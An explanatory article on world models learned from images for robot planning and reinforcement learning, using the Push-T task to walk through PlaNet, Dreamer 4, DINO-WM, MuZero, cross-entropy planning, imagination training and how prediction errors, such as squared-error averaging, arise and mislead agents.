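# World models learned from images: how prediction errors affect planning and exploration

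## What is a world model, and where can its errors do harm?

A world model predicts what an agent, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a driverless car, would see next if it took a given action. It bases the prediction on what the agent sees now, and often also predicts how much reward the action would bring. Engineers also call it a forward model, because it predicts forward from an action to its effect. An agent with a good world model can compare actions before taking any of them, much as a chess player looks a few moves ahead. A chess player is given the rules, but a world model has to learn them from recordings of past actions and what followed.

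Recordings are finite, so the predictions are sometimes wrong. A wrong prediction can lead the agent to a bad action. If the agent is still learning, it gets its data from its own actions, so a wrong prediction can also change what it can learn next.

*World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), distinguishes a narrow sense of "world model", a learned predictor of the next state and reward, from a broader one that covers many kinds of general-purpose simulators. Planning errors are easiest to identify in models of the narrow kind, because each prediction belongs to a particular action and can be compared with a real outcome.

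### The Push-T task

A standard test for such systems is Push-T, in which a robot must slide a T-shaped block across a flat surface into a goal pose, meaning a position and an angle. The robot cannot grip the block. It pushes with a round tip, the pusher, that touches the T at one point, so a push that corrects the angle can easily spoil the position. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapted the task from *Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (Florence, Lynch and colleagues, 2021), where a simulated arm pushed a block into a square zone.

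The state is everything about the present that affects what happens next. In simulated Push-T, the controller in *Revisiting the "Push-T" Robot Manipulation Task with Agentic Robotics* (Xie, Chen and Goldberg, 2026) represents it with five numbers: two for the pusher's position, two for the block's position and one for the block's angle. An observation is what the agent receives, which for a visual system is a camera image, often 224 pixels on each side. An action is one command. In the version of Push-T used in *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026), it is a two-dimensional displacement of the point the pusher moves towards.

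A reward is a number that scores what just happened, for instance 1 if the block lies on the goal and 0 otherwise. The return adds up the rewards from now on and counts later ones for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that is 30 steps away adds 0.74 to the return, and the same reward 100 steps away adds 0.37, so the agent gets a higher return by reaching the reward sooner. A policy is a rule that turns what the agent has observed into an action. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning for finding policies with a high expected return.

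Push-T also has a version without rewards. In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) instead gave the robot a goal image showing where the block and the pusher should end up. Jia and colleagues kept this set-up. They count the block as delivered if it ends within 20 units and 20 degrees of its goal pose, in a workspace 512 units wide. The official criterion is stricter and also requires the pusher to end in the right place.

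A camera image usually shows only part of the state. One frame of Push-T shows where the block is, but not how anything is moving. Zhou and colleagues found that planning succeeded in 76% of trials when the model received only the latest frame, and in 92% when it received the latest three. A single frame was evidently enough most of the time. Their main tests use 50 pairs of start and goal, and if this comparison did too, the gap is eight trials.

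Other parts of the state don't show in a still image. *PhysiCalWorld* (2026) describes a Push-T variant in which the block's centre of mass is at a random spot inside the T, fixed for the whole trial. A push in line with the centre of mass mostly slides the block, and a push to one side turns it. Two trials can therefore start from identical images, receive identical pushes and end differently. The only clue to the centre of mass is how the block moved under earlier pushes. On a real table the arm can also hide the block from the camera, which is why Chi and colleagues required their arm to withdraw to an end zone once the T was in place. Researchers call such tasks partially observable. A common solution is to compress the recent images into a latent state, a compact vector or grid of numbers that represents them inside the model.

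Push-T itself is no longer hard. Xie and colleagues asked a coding agent, Claude Code with the model Fable 5, to write a controller for the simulated task. The program succeeded in all 200 test trials when it received the exact state, and a version that worked from images succeeded 97.2% of the time. A public copy of Diffusion Policy, trained on 200 human demonstrations, succeeded 62.5% of the time. But the agent wrote its controller by running and revising code in the simulator, and a robot in an ordinary kitchen has no exact simulator to run. The simulator is still useful for studying world models because it can execute any sequence of actions, which lets researchers compare the predicted outcome with the real one.

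### Learning with and without a model

An agent can learn Push-T by trial and error alone. It tries pushes, collects rewards, and shifts its policy towards the actions that tended to precede high returns. Researchers call this model-free reinforcement learning because nothing in the procedure predicts what the block will do. Its advantage is that there is no model to be wrong, but it needs a great many real pushes. If the only reward comes when the block reaches the goal, the agent learns very little from a failed attempt, and a policy for one goal pose may be useless for another.

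Learning a forward model changes what counts as a lesson. Every recorded push comes with its own right answer, namely the image that followed. A push that sends the T off in the wrong direction is as good a training example as one that delivers it. In symbols, the model estimates

$$p(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t),$$

the probability of each possible next state and reward, for the current state $s_t$ and action $a_t$. Systems that work from a goal image leave out the reward. Their model serves for any goal, because a new task means a new picture and the same physics.

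The agent looks further ahead by feeding each predicted state back into the model, along with the next action, to predict the state after that. The resulting chain of predictions is called a rollout. Planning means searching over rollouts for the action sequence with the best predicted outcome, and the planner is the procedure that does this. Jia and colleagues study a planner that uses the cross-entropy method, which samples many sequences, keeps the best, and samples again around them. It scores 9,000 sequences to produce a single plan. Trying them all on a real table would take seven and a half hours at three seconds each. The agent can also use the model for imagination training, in which it practises its policy on rollouts instead of on the real block.

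### From Dyna to the systems of 2026

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, traces world models to two origins in 1990. One is Richard Sutton's Dyna, in which an agent learns a model from real experience and then uses it as a substitute for the environment. The classic version simulates only one step at a time, starting from a state and an action drawn from the agent's past (*Locality Sensitive Sparse Encoding for Learning World Models Online*, 2024). The other is Jürgen Schmidhuber's technical report *Making the World Differentiable*, which paired a controller network with a second network that predicted future inputs from past inputs and actions. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, revived the idea for images. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play, trained one network to compress each frame and another to predict the next compressed frame,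 and put a very small controller on top. In a car-racing game, that controller, with 867 parameters, averaged 906 points, above the 900 needed to solve the game. In a game about dodging fireballs, they trained the controller entirely on the model's predictions. It then survived about 1,100 time steps in the real game, above the 750 needed to solve it.

Current systems differ mainly in what the model is for, as the overview in *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) shows. Some models are used directly as simulators. Google DeepMind's Genie models generate worlds that a user can move around in, and in February 2026 the driverless-car company Waymo adopted Genie 3 to simulate rare events on the road. Systems in the Dreamer family train a policy inside the model, which is called imagination training, and the policy then runs without the model. *Coupled Local and Global World Models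 for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes the same approach on a real robot arm. A model learns Push-T from four hours of play data, and the policy trains from scratch inside the model, without human demonstrations. Planning systems such as DINO-WM and LeWorldModel keep using the model while the robot acts. LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics card in a few hours. *WorldPlanner* (2025) also plans this way, for tasks that include pushing a T and pushing a chain.

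### The loop, and where errors enter it

Most of these systems go through some version of the same loop. For a Push-T robot it runs as follows.

1. Collect data. The robot pushes the block about and stores each image, the action it took and the image that followed. Random motion is a poor start, because the pusher would seldom do anything interesting to the block, so the *PhysiCalWorld* researchers trained a separate policy just to gather data. Zhou and colleagues replayed expert trajectories with various amounts of noise, 18,500 in all.
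2. Train the model. It predicts the next image, or the next latent state, for each recorded action, and the training procedure adjusts it to shrink the gap between prediction and record.
3. Plan or practise. A planner searches the model's rollouts for a good action sequence, or a policy trains on them.
4. Act. A planning robot often executes only the first part of its plan, looks again and plans afresh, a scheme known as model-predictive control.
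5. Add the new images and actions to the data, and go back to step 2.

Ha and Schmidhuber found that one pass was enough for their games. They expected harder tasks to need many passes, because an agent can reach some parts of its world only after it has learned how to get there.

In online learning, an agent keeps repeating the loop, training on data it collects itself. In offline learning, the model trains once on a fixed dataset, and the robot then plans and acts without returning to step 2. Zhou and colleagues favour offline learning. They argue that an online model is accurate only around the behaviour the agent was practising, so each new task requires more training, whereas one dataset can serve many tasks if it is varied enough. Similarly, Maes and colleagues say that the recorded behaviour in their offline training has to cover how the environment works, though it doesn't have to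 be good.

A prediction error can do harm at two points in this loop. The first is the agent's choice of its current action. For example, the model may predict that a push near the end of the crossbar will slide the T straight to its goal when the push will actually spin it. The planner picks that push, and the block ends up facing the wrong way. Replanning repairs some of the damage because the next image shows where the block really is. Zhou and colleagues found that replanning along the way, rather than executing a whole plan without new images, raised success from 86% to 90% on Push-T and from 74% to 96% on a task where the agent must get through a door in a wall.

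The error can also bias the data the robot collects. The robot gets direct evidence only about the pushes it makes, so if the model wrongly rates a good push as useless, the planner skips that push and the error may never be corrected. In offline learning, the model's errors cannot affect the data because the dataset already exists, but the model also cannot learn from the robot's failures.

An agent that learns online can use each action to exploit or to explore. Exploiting means taking the action that looks best on current knowledge. Exploring means taking an action that looks worse, or whose outcome is uncertain, to learn from the result. A Push-T robot that only exploits will keep approaching the block from whichever side its model predicts is best, even if the other side is quicker. Exploration is more worthwhile the longer the robot will go on working, because it can use what it learns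 only in later pushes.

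## How is a world model learned from images and used to choose actions?

A recording from Push-T contains an image, a push, the next image and perhaps a reward. Designers of world models must choose which of these to predict. *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues, 2020) sorts the options into five designs. One predicts only rewards, from the recent images and a list of future actions. The other four also predict images. Their rollouts either feed each predicted image back into the model or run through latent states. In either case, the model can predict the reward from the predicted image or from the latent state.

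Even if the agent only needs to know the reward, training a model to predict images gives it much more feedback. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, the size in their experiments, holds 12,288 numbers, and the training procedure can correct the model on every one of them. A reward is a single number. If it is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, a model that always predicts 0 will be right about nearly every recorded push without having learned how the block moves. In their tests, models that predicted images generally scored higher than the reward-only model. However, most of an image may be irrelevant, so a model of a real table could use much of its capacity to predict wood grain and shadows.

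The usual argument for latent states is that they make planning faster. A planner compares thousands of action sequences, and a latent model can score all of them without producing an image.

### PlaNet, a recurrent latent model

PlaNet is a useful example because many later systems reuse its parts. In *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018), it learned six simulated control tasks from images alone, including swinging up a pole and making a two-legged figure walk. It uses the latent state for both rollouts and reward predictions. Its four parts are trained together.

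- The encoder, $q(s_t \mid o_{\le t}, a_{<t})$, turns the images up to now ($o_{\le t}$) and the earlier actions ($a_{<t}$) into a latent state $s_t$. Its output is a probability distribution, with a mean and a spread for each of 30 numbers.
- The transition model, $p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, predicts the same latent state from the previous one and the action, without the new image.
- The decoder, $p(o_t \mid s_t)$, reconstructs the image from the latent state.
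- The reward head, $p(r_t \mid s_t)$, predicts the reward from the latent state.

Training adjusts all four to maximize the following sum, plus a similar term for the rewards, over a recorded sequence of $T$ steps.

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln p(o_t \mid s_t)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big[\,q(s_t \mid o_{\le t}, a_{<t})\;\|\;p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\,\big]\big]\Big)$$

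$\mathbb{E}_q$ is an average over latent states drawn from the encoder's distribution. The first term, the reconstruction term, is the log probability that the decoder assigns to the recorded image. With PlaNet's decoder, increasing this term amounts to reducing the squared difference between the reconstructed and recorded pixels.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero only if the two are identical. Here it compares the encoder's distribution, which takes account of the new image, with the transition model's prediction, which doesn't. Suppose one latent number tracks the block's horizontal position, and the transition model predicts 0.5 while the encoder gives 0.8. If both distributions have a standard deviation of 0.1, the divergence is $0.3^2 / (2 \times 0.1^2) = 4.5$. If both have a standard deviation of 0.3, it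 is only 0.5. The same error is therefore penalized more when the model's prediction was confident.

The model needs both terms. Without the reconstruction term, the encoder could map every image to the same latent state. The transition model would then predict that state perfectly, but the model would be useless. If the reconstruction term were used alone, the latent states could describe each image in detail, but nothing would train the transition model to predict them. The divergence term also discourages the encoder from producing latent states that the transition model can't predict, which pushes the encoder to leave out unpredictable detail.

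The transition model needs some memory, because the last latent state may lack something that an earlier image showed. PlaNet therefore splits the state into a deterministic part $h_t$ and a random part $s_t$:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad s_t \sim p(s_t \mid h_t)$$

Here $f$ is a recurrent neural network, which updates a running summary at each step. The summary is deterministic, so it carries information forward reliably. The random part lets the model represent several possible futures, for example that a pushed block may slide or spin. Researchers call the combination a recurrent state-space model, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still presents it as a common structure for learning from pixels. When Hafner and colleagues removed the deterministic part, performance fell. When they removed the random part, the agent did not learn at all. They suggest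 that the random part helps because the tasks look random to an agent that can't observe the whole starting state, or because the noise makes the planner leave a safety margin.

PlaNet began with five episodes of random actions. After every 100 training updates, it collected another episode by planning with the current model and adding noise to the actions. After 500 episodes, it performed about as well as D4PG, a strong model-free method, did after 100,000 episodes, except on a task that involved spinning an object with a finger.

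The first Dreamer systems kept the recurrent state-space model but replaced planning with a policy trained on rollouts. According to *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026), the first Dreamer represented the latent state with continuous numbers, and the second and third used discrete codes.

### Dreamer 4, which generates the next latent state

Recurrent models work well in narrow environments but fit varied video poorly. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which borrows its design from video generators and is trained in two stages.

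The first stage trains a tokenizer, which consists of one network that compresses each video frame into a small set of number lists and another that turns the lists back into a frame. Training hides a random share of each frame's patches, up to 90%, and the tokenizer has to reconstruct the frame from the rest. Hafner and colleagues found that this masking made the generated videos more spatially consistent. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) built a smaller model of the same kind, with 350 million parameters compared with Dreamer 4's 2 billion. Its tokenizer cuts each 224-by-224-pixel frame, which contains 150,528 numbers, into 256 patches and compresses them into 64 lists of 64 numbers, or 4,096 in all.

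The second stage freezes the tokenizer and trains a dynamics model to predict the next frame's compressed form. The dynamics model is a transformer, a network in which each element of a sequence can use information from other elements. The sequence contains both frames and actions. *CausalDreamer* (2026) explains that the elements of a frame use information from each other and from earlier frames, but never from later frames, which would not exist yet at the time of a real prediction.

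The dynamics model generates a frame by removing noise. During training, the procedure blends the true compressed frame $x_1$ with random noise $x_0$,

$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,x_0 + \tau\,x_1,$$

where $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean frame). The network receives the blend, the earlier frames and the actions, and has to recover the clean frame. Afterwards it can generate a new frame by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up in several steps. Different starting noise can lead to different futures, so the noise has the same role as the random part of PlaNet's state. Each frame in a training clip gets its own noise level, which teaches the network to work from a clean past towards a noisy next frame.

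Ordinary systems of this type take 64 or more cleaning steps per frame, which is too slow for imagination training. Dreamer 4 takes four. Its network receives the step size as an input and is trained so that one large step gives the same result as two steps half that size. Hafner and colleagues found that a basic version with 64 steps produced 0.8 frames per second. Cutting the steps to four raised the speed to 9.1 frames per second, but it also raised the Fréchet video distance, a measure of how much generated video differs from real video, from 306 to 875. Training on step sizes brought the distance back down to 329 at the same speed. With further changes, the final model ran at 21 frames per second, as fast as the video game Minecraft, with a distance of 57.

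PlaNet trains its encoder together with its transition model, but Dreamer 4 finishes training its tokenizer before it starts training its dynamics model. The tokenizer therefore can't adjust its compressed frames to make them easier to predict. However, it can learn from video without recorded actions, and the dynamics model can learn mostly from such video. Hafner and colleagues trained on 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft and supplied the keyboard and mouse actions for only 100 of them. On two measures of image similarity, the model achieved 85% and 100% of the gain that actions for all the hours would have brought. This matters for robots because far more video exists without recorded motor commands than with them.

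### DINO-WM and JEPA-WMs, which predict frozen features

Another approach uses a pretrained image encoder and keeps it fixed. DINO-WM, by Zhou and colleagues, uses DINOv2, a network trained on a large collection of ordinary images. DINOv2 divides a frame into 196 patches and represents each patch with 384 numbers, called features. The main advantage over raw pixels is that the features already separate objects from background and record where the objects are, so the world model only has to learn how the features change. Compression matters less, since each frame still takes about 75,000 numbers.

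A second network, the predictor, takes the features of up to three recent frames and the actions, and outputs the features of the next frame. Its training loss is the squared distance between predicted and actual features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big\lVert\, p_\theta\big(\mathrm{enc}(o_{t-H:t}),\, \phi(a_{t-H:t})\big) - \mathrm{enc}(o_{t+1}) \,\big\rVert^2$$

Here $\mathrm{enc}$ is the frozen encoder, $o_{t-H:t}$ are the recent images, $\phi$ is a small network that prepares the actions, and $p_\theta$ is the predictor with adjustable parameters $\theta$. On Push-T, "next" means five simulator steps later, because neighbouring frames look so alike that the model would learn little from predicting them. Each model step therefore receives five actions at once.

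Zhou and colleagues trained the predictor without a loss on images, and trained a decoder only so that people could look at the predictions. When they also trained the predictor through the decoder, success on Push-T dropped from 92% to 80%. They think reconstructing pixels brings in features irrelevant to the task. Letting the predictor use later frames during training lowered success even more, because it could copy what it was supposed to predict. With three frames of history, its success rate fell to 8%.

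Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, call this family JEPA-WMs. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, Yann LeCun's proposal to predict a representation of the data instead of the data itself. The team swapped one component at a time and found that features from DINO encoders gave clearly better plans than features from V-JEPA encoders, which were trained on video. They attribute this to DINO's sharper object outlines. When each object occupies its own patches, a moving block changes only a few of them. Larger encoders and deeper predictors did not help in simulation but did help on recordings of real robot arms.

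They also tested whether a model's predictions depend on the actions it is given, because a model that ignored actions could still produce believable video but would be useless for planning. From one starting image, they ran two fixed action sequences through each model. In one, the gripper closes on a cup and lifts, and in the other, it opens and lifts, so the cup should rise only in the first. Their best model predicted this difference better than DINO-WM did.

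If an encoder and a predictor learn together and the only loss is the distance between predicted and actual features, the encoder can bring the loss to zero by giving every image the same features. PlaNet prevents this collapse with its reconstruction term, and a frozen encoder avoids it. For systems that learn the encoder, *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) lists two other standard protections: an extra loss that keeps the features varied, and a slowly updated copy of the encoder. LeWorldModel, a small system by Maes and colleagues, learns its encoder from raw pixels and plans up to 48 times faster than models built on large frozen encoders.

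These predictors give one outcome for each action, while PlaNet and Dreamer 4 can sample several. If a push could send the block left or right, the squared loss trains the predictor towards the average of the two. Terver and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, though it rarely shows up in their simulated tasks because those are deterministic.

### MuZero, which predicts only what a decision needs

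MuZero has no use for a reconstructed image, a goal image or realistic features. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained its latent state to predict three quantities. They are the immediate reward $r$, the value $v$, meaning the expected return from here on, and the policy $p$, meaning the probability of choosing each action. The model runs $K = 5$ steps ahead on the recorded actions, and the loss adds up the errors at every step:

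$$\text{loss} = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \big( E_r(k) + E_v(k) + E_p(k) \big)$$

The three terms are the errors in the reward, value and policy the model predicts $k$ steps ahead. The predicted reward should match the reward the game gave. The predicted value should match the final result in a board game, or the next few rewards plus an estimate of the rewards after that in a video game. The predicted policy should match the outcome of MuZero's search, which grows a tree of possible moves and visits promising branches more often. The full loss also includes a small penalty on large network weights. MuZero had to learn the consequences of the rules that AlphaZero was given, yet it matched AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi.

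MuZero's latent state does not need to match the true state or contain enough information to reconstruct the image. In Push-T, such a model could treat two tables of different colours as the same, which saves capacity. It could also discard the block's angle if the angle never affected the reward, which becomes a problem when the task changes. DINO-WM can take a new goal image without further training, but MuZero's latent state contains only what was useful under its old rewards. Babaeizadeh and colleagues therefore count MuZero among the reward-only designs.

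### Turning a goal image into a cost

Once a model can predict, a planner needs some way to say which prediction is best. PlaNet adds up the predicted rewards along a rollout. DINO-WM has no rewards, so it compares the end of the rollout with the goal image:

$$c(a) = \lVert \hat{z}_H(a) - z_g \rVert^2$$

Here $a$ is now a whole sequence of actions, $\hat{z}_H(a)$ is the set of features the model predicts after $H$ steps of it, and $z_g$ is the encoding of the goal image. A low cost means that the predicted final scene resembles the goal. On Push-T, Jia and colleagues used Terver and colleagues' version of the cost, with $H = 6$ model steps, or 30 simulator steps. This version adds one tenth of the squared distance between the pusher's predicted and desired positions. The robot reads the pusher's position from its own sensors.

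The sensor term helps because image features are coarse. In a simulation by Terver and colleagues, an arm planning without it got close to the goal and then wavered back and forth, because the last small movements barely changed the features. The cost also compares whole scenes without encoding which objects matter to the task, so a misplaced pusher adds to it as well as a misplaced block. It depends only on the end of the rollout, so two plans that finish in the same place have the same cost even if one of them knocks the block about on the way.

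### The cross-entropy method, worked through once

The cross-entropy method (CEM) searches for the lowest-cost action sequence by sampling. In a toy version of Push-T, a plan could be a single push described by two numbers. These are the push's length in centimetres and its offset, which is how far from the block's centre the pusher makes contact and determines how much the block turns. Suppose the model's predictions give the cost $(\text{length} - 6)^2 + (\text{offset} - 1)^2$. The planner doesn't have this formula and can only find the cost of a push by trying it in the model.

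CEM starts with a broad guess, here a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 2 for the length, and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for the offset. It draws six candidates and scores them with the model.

| Candidate | Length | Offset | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | 20 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| D | 5 | −2 | 10 |
| E | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 7 | 2 | 2 |

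It keeps the three candidates with the lowest cost, E, F and C, called the elites, and fits a new distribution to them. The mean length is now $(5 + 7 + 4)/3 = 5.3$ and the mean offset is $(1 + 2 + 0)/3 = 1$. This new mean has a cost of 0.44, lower than any candidate so far. The standard deviations shrink from 2 to about 1.2 for length and 0.8 for offset. The next six candidates come from this narrower distribution, and after a few more rounds the samples cluster around a length of 6 and an offset of 1. DINO-WM's standard planner executes the final mean, which the model may never have scored.

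Real plans are much larger. In the tests of Jia and colleagues, a plan has six model steps, each with five pushes of two numbers, so CEM searches over 60 numbers at once. It draws 300 samples in each of 30 iterations, which gives the 9,000 evaluated plans, and keeps the best 10 each time. PlaNet evaluates 10,000 plans, in 10 iterations of 1,000 samples, and keeps the best 100 each time. The search is slow with a large frozen encoder. Zhou and colleagues measured 53 seconds on one graphics card for only 1,000 plans. CEM may miss the plans that the model rates best, and the model may also rate plans incorrectly.

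Because the world model is a neural network, a planner can also calculate how a small change to each push would alter the cost, and keep adjusting the pushes in the direction that lowers it. Zhou and colleagues found that this method, gradient descent, had 28% success on Push-T against 86% for CEM when neither could replan. Terver and colleagues found that it excelled at simulated arm tasks where moving straight towards the goal works, but got stuck on Push-T and in mazes. To turn the T, the pusher may first have to travel around to the far side, and a search that accepts only immediate improvements won't find that detour.

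### Replanning

A robot that carries out a long plan without taking new images depends on every prediction in the plan. Model-predictive control limits this dependence by starting each new plan from the encoding of a new image instead of the old plan's predicted states.

Designers choose how much of a plan to execute before replanning. PlaNet replans at every decision, starting each search from the same broad distribution so that it doesn't settle into an earlier mistake. On Push-T, DINO-WM executes the whole plan and may then replan, for up to three rounds (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*). Yin, Xie and colleagues counted the failures after each round for DINO-WM and a related model on two navigation tasks. Of 600 episodes, 179 were failures after the first plan and 33 after the third. The extra rounds helped much less on Push-T, where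 the related model failed in 23 of 150 episodes after the first plan and 19 at the end, perhaps because a robot that misses a doorway can try again from where it stands, while a badly pushed block is harder to recover.

Replanning can also conflict with the goal-image cost. If the planner looks 30 steps ahead but the robot executes only the first five before replanning, the cost scores a predicted scene that the robot may never reach. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, found that this mismatch can make a sound model look bad. When they instead scored the scene predicted for the end of the executed steps, planning recovered on Push-T and on a two-room task.

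### Training a policy in imagination

Searching through thousands of plans before each move takes a lot of computation. Imagination training does the work in advance by using the model to train an actor (the policy) and a critic, a network that estimates the return from a given state. Dreamer 4 uses this method.

1. The actor first learns to copy the human players in the dataset, and a reward head learns to predict the recorded rewards.
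2. The model takes a short stretch of recorded video as a starting point. The actor picks an action, the model generates the next frame in compressed form, and the two alternate to produce a rollout.
3. The reward head gives each imagined step a reward, and the critic estimates the return from each state.
4. The training procedure combines these into a target return for every step, trains the critic to predict it, and adjusts the actor.

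The target return, which researchers call the λ-return, works backwards from the end of the rollout:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\big((1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1} + \lambda R_{t+1}\big)$$

Here $r_t$ is the imagined reward, $v_{t+1}$ is the critic's estimate for the next state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which is 0.997 in Dreamer 4. The number $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, the target uses one imagined reward and then the critic's estimate. At 1, it uses every imagined reward up to the end of the rollout, and the critic's last estimate covers everything after that. This lets the actor account for rewards beyond the rollout, while a planner with a goal-image cost can't account for anything beyond its final predicted step.

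If an action leads to a higher return than the critic expected, training makes the actor more likely to choose it again, and otherwise less likely. Hafner and colleagues use only the direction of this difference, not its size, so that tasks with large rewards don't dominate training. They tested Dreamer 4 on finding diamonds in Minecraft, which takes human players about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. Dreamer 4 learned from recordings of human players and never played the game during training. It found diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long episodes and crafted an iron pickaxe, an intermediate step, in 29%. An agent built on Gemma 3, a general vision-language model, and trained to copy the same players crafted the pickaxe in 11%.

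Model errors affect planning when actions are being chosen, and imagination training when the actor is learning. Take the crossbar push from before, which the model wrongly predicts will slide the T straight. A planner that tries it can recover by replanning, although the model will still make the same mistake next time. An actor may practise the push in thousands of imagined rollouts, each with a reward at the end, until it learns to choose that push consistently. On the real table, the actor responds to new images without any rollout, so no prediction can go wrong at that moment. But it also has no plan to revise, so it will keep choosing the push until someone retrains it. Model errors can also reach the actor through the critic, which learns from the same imagined outcomes and may pass a wrong estimate back to many earlier states.

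Some systems combine a learned policy with search at decision time. Terver and colleagues describe TD-MPC2, which trains a policy and then starts its search from the actions the policy outputs. MuZero also uses a learned policy and value to guide its search.

Dreamer 4 includes several precautions against a world model that predicts success too readily. Half of its training clips show a player accomplishing one of the tasks, which is useful for learning to act. Hafner and colleagues leave those clips out when they train the dynamics, because a model trained mostly on successes would generate them too often. They also don't give the current task to the part of the network that predicts frames. Otherwise the model could learn that diamonds tend to appear when the task is to find them, whatever the actor does. And they penalise the actor for moving far from the human behaviour that it first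 copied. The recordings only show what happened after actions that people took, so the penalty keeps the actor close to behaviour the model was trained on, but it rules out some strategies that no player tried.

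## Where do the prediction errors come from?

A Push-T model may predict that a push will slide the block when the push actually spins it. This error could have any of the following causes, which need different fixes.

| Cause | How it could arise in Push-T | Would more recordings help? |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in coverage | Nobody recorded pushes near the end of the crossbar | Yes, if they include such pushes |
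| Limited capacity | The network is too small to represent how the block turns at every point of contact | No, the network has to grow |
| Hidden state | The block's centre of mass is off-centre, and the model receives only the latest image | Only if the model also receives earlier images |
| True randomness | The same push on the same block sometimes slides it and sometimes spins it | No, though the model can learn how often each happens |
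| Loss that counts pixels | The pusher covers so few pixels that training barely corrects its position | Not much, the loss has to change |

Coverage is how well the training data represent the states and actions that the model will have to make predictions about. Gaps in coverage cause epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment and remains however much data is collected. For example, someone who has seen a coin tossed three times has both kinds of uncertainty about the next toss. A thousand more tosses would show whether the coin is fair, but not how it will land next.

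Talvitie, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add a third source of error, model inadequacy. A model is inadequate if even its best possible parameters give wrong predictions, because the network is too small or its design rules out the right answer. Hidden state often causes such errors. In the *PhysiCalWorld* version of Push-T, for example, a model that receives one image can't distinguish the effects of the off-centre mass from randomness, though they aren't random.

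### Why squared error predicts an average

Many world models, including DINO-WM, learn by reducing the squared difference between a single prediction and what happened. Suppose a push sends the block to position $y_L$ with probability $1-p$ and to $y_R$ with probability $p$. The expected loss of a prediction $\hat{y}$ is

$$R(\hat{y}) = (1-p)\,(y_L - \hat{y})^2 + p\,(y_R - \hat{y})^2,$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives the best prediction,

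$$\hat{y}^* = (1-p)\,y_L + p\,y_R.$$

If a block ends up 10 centimetres to the left or 10 centimetres to the right equally often, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is that it stays where it is, which never happens. More data doesn't fix this, because it only makes the estimate of the average more exact. Porcher, Carion and colleagues (2026) show in *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* that, in general, the prediction that minimizes squared error is the mean of the possible futures given the present. Minimizing absolute error gives the median instead, but with two equally likely outcomes the midpoint is still among the best predictions.

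Talvitie and colleagues built a small problem, Go-Right, to show what such an average can do to an agent that plans with it. The agent starts at the left end of a hallway, ten steps from a prize at the right end. Each step right gives a reward of −1, and moving left gives 0. If the agent wins the prize, each move right gives a reward of 3 for as long as it stays there. With a discount factor of 0.9, the ten steps contribute about −6.5 to the return and the prize contributes about 10.5, so the trip is worthwhile. But an agent that has never found the prize will learn to stay on the left.

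The agent wins only if a status light is at full intensity when it arrives. Two other lights, the prize indicators, both come on if it wins and stay off otherwise. None of this is random. The status light has three possible intensities, and its two most recent intensities determine the next. A model that receives only the present intensity can't predict the next one, because all three follow it equally often. Given only the present intensity, the chance of a win is one in three, so the model minimizes squared error by predicting one third for each indicator. In the real hallway, each indicator is either on or off, apart from a small fixed offset in the readings.

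The researchers wrote this model by hand as the exact least-squares solution, so neither too little data nor poor training can explain its errors. Their agent stores its estimates of future return in a lookup table that treats an indicator below one half as off, so in effect the model never predicts the prize.

The agent learned by extending each real step with predicted steps and using the result to update its estimates. With sequences of five steps, it never learned to go right. With sequences of two steps, only one predicted, it did slightly better but still failed. Q-learning, a standard model-free method, learned a good policy from the same kind of experience, and an agent with a perfect model learned a better policy. Shortening the sequences is a common way to limit the effect of model error, but it doesn't help when the first predicted step is wrong.

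A model that samples possible futures doesn't predict their average, but it must also sample the right combinations. Talvitie and colleagues also tried a model that turned on each indicator light at random with probability one third. Because it sampled the two lights separately, both came on in one arrival in nine instead of one in three, and the agent failed again. In a version with ten lights, the probability of winning under the model fell to 1 in 59,049, although the task was the same.

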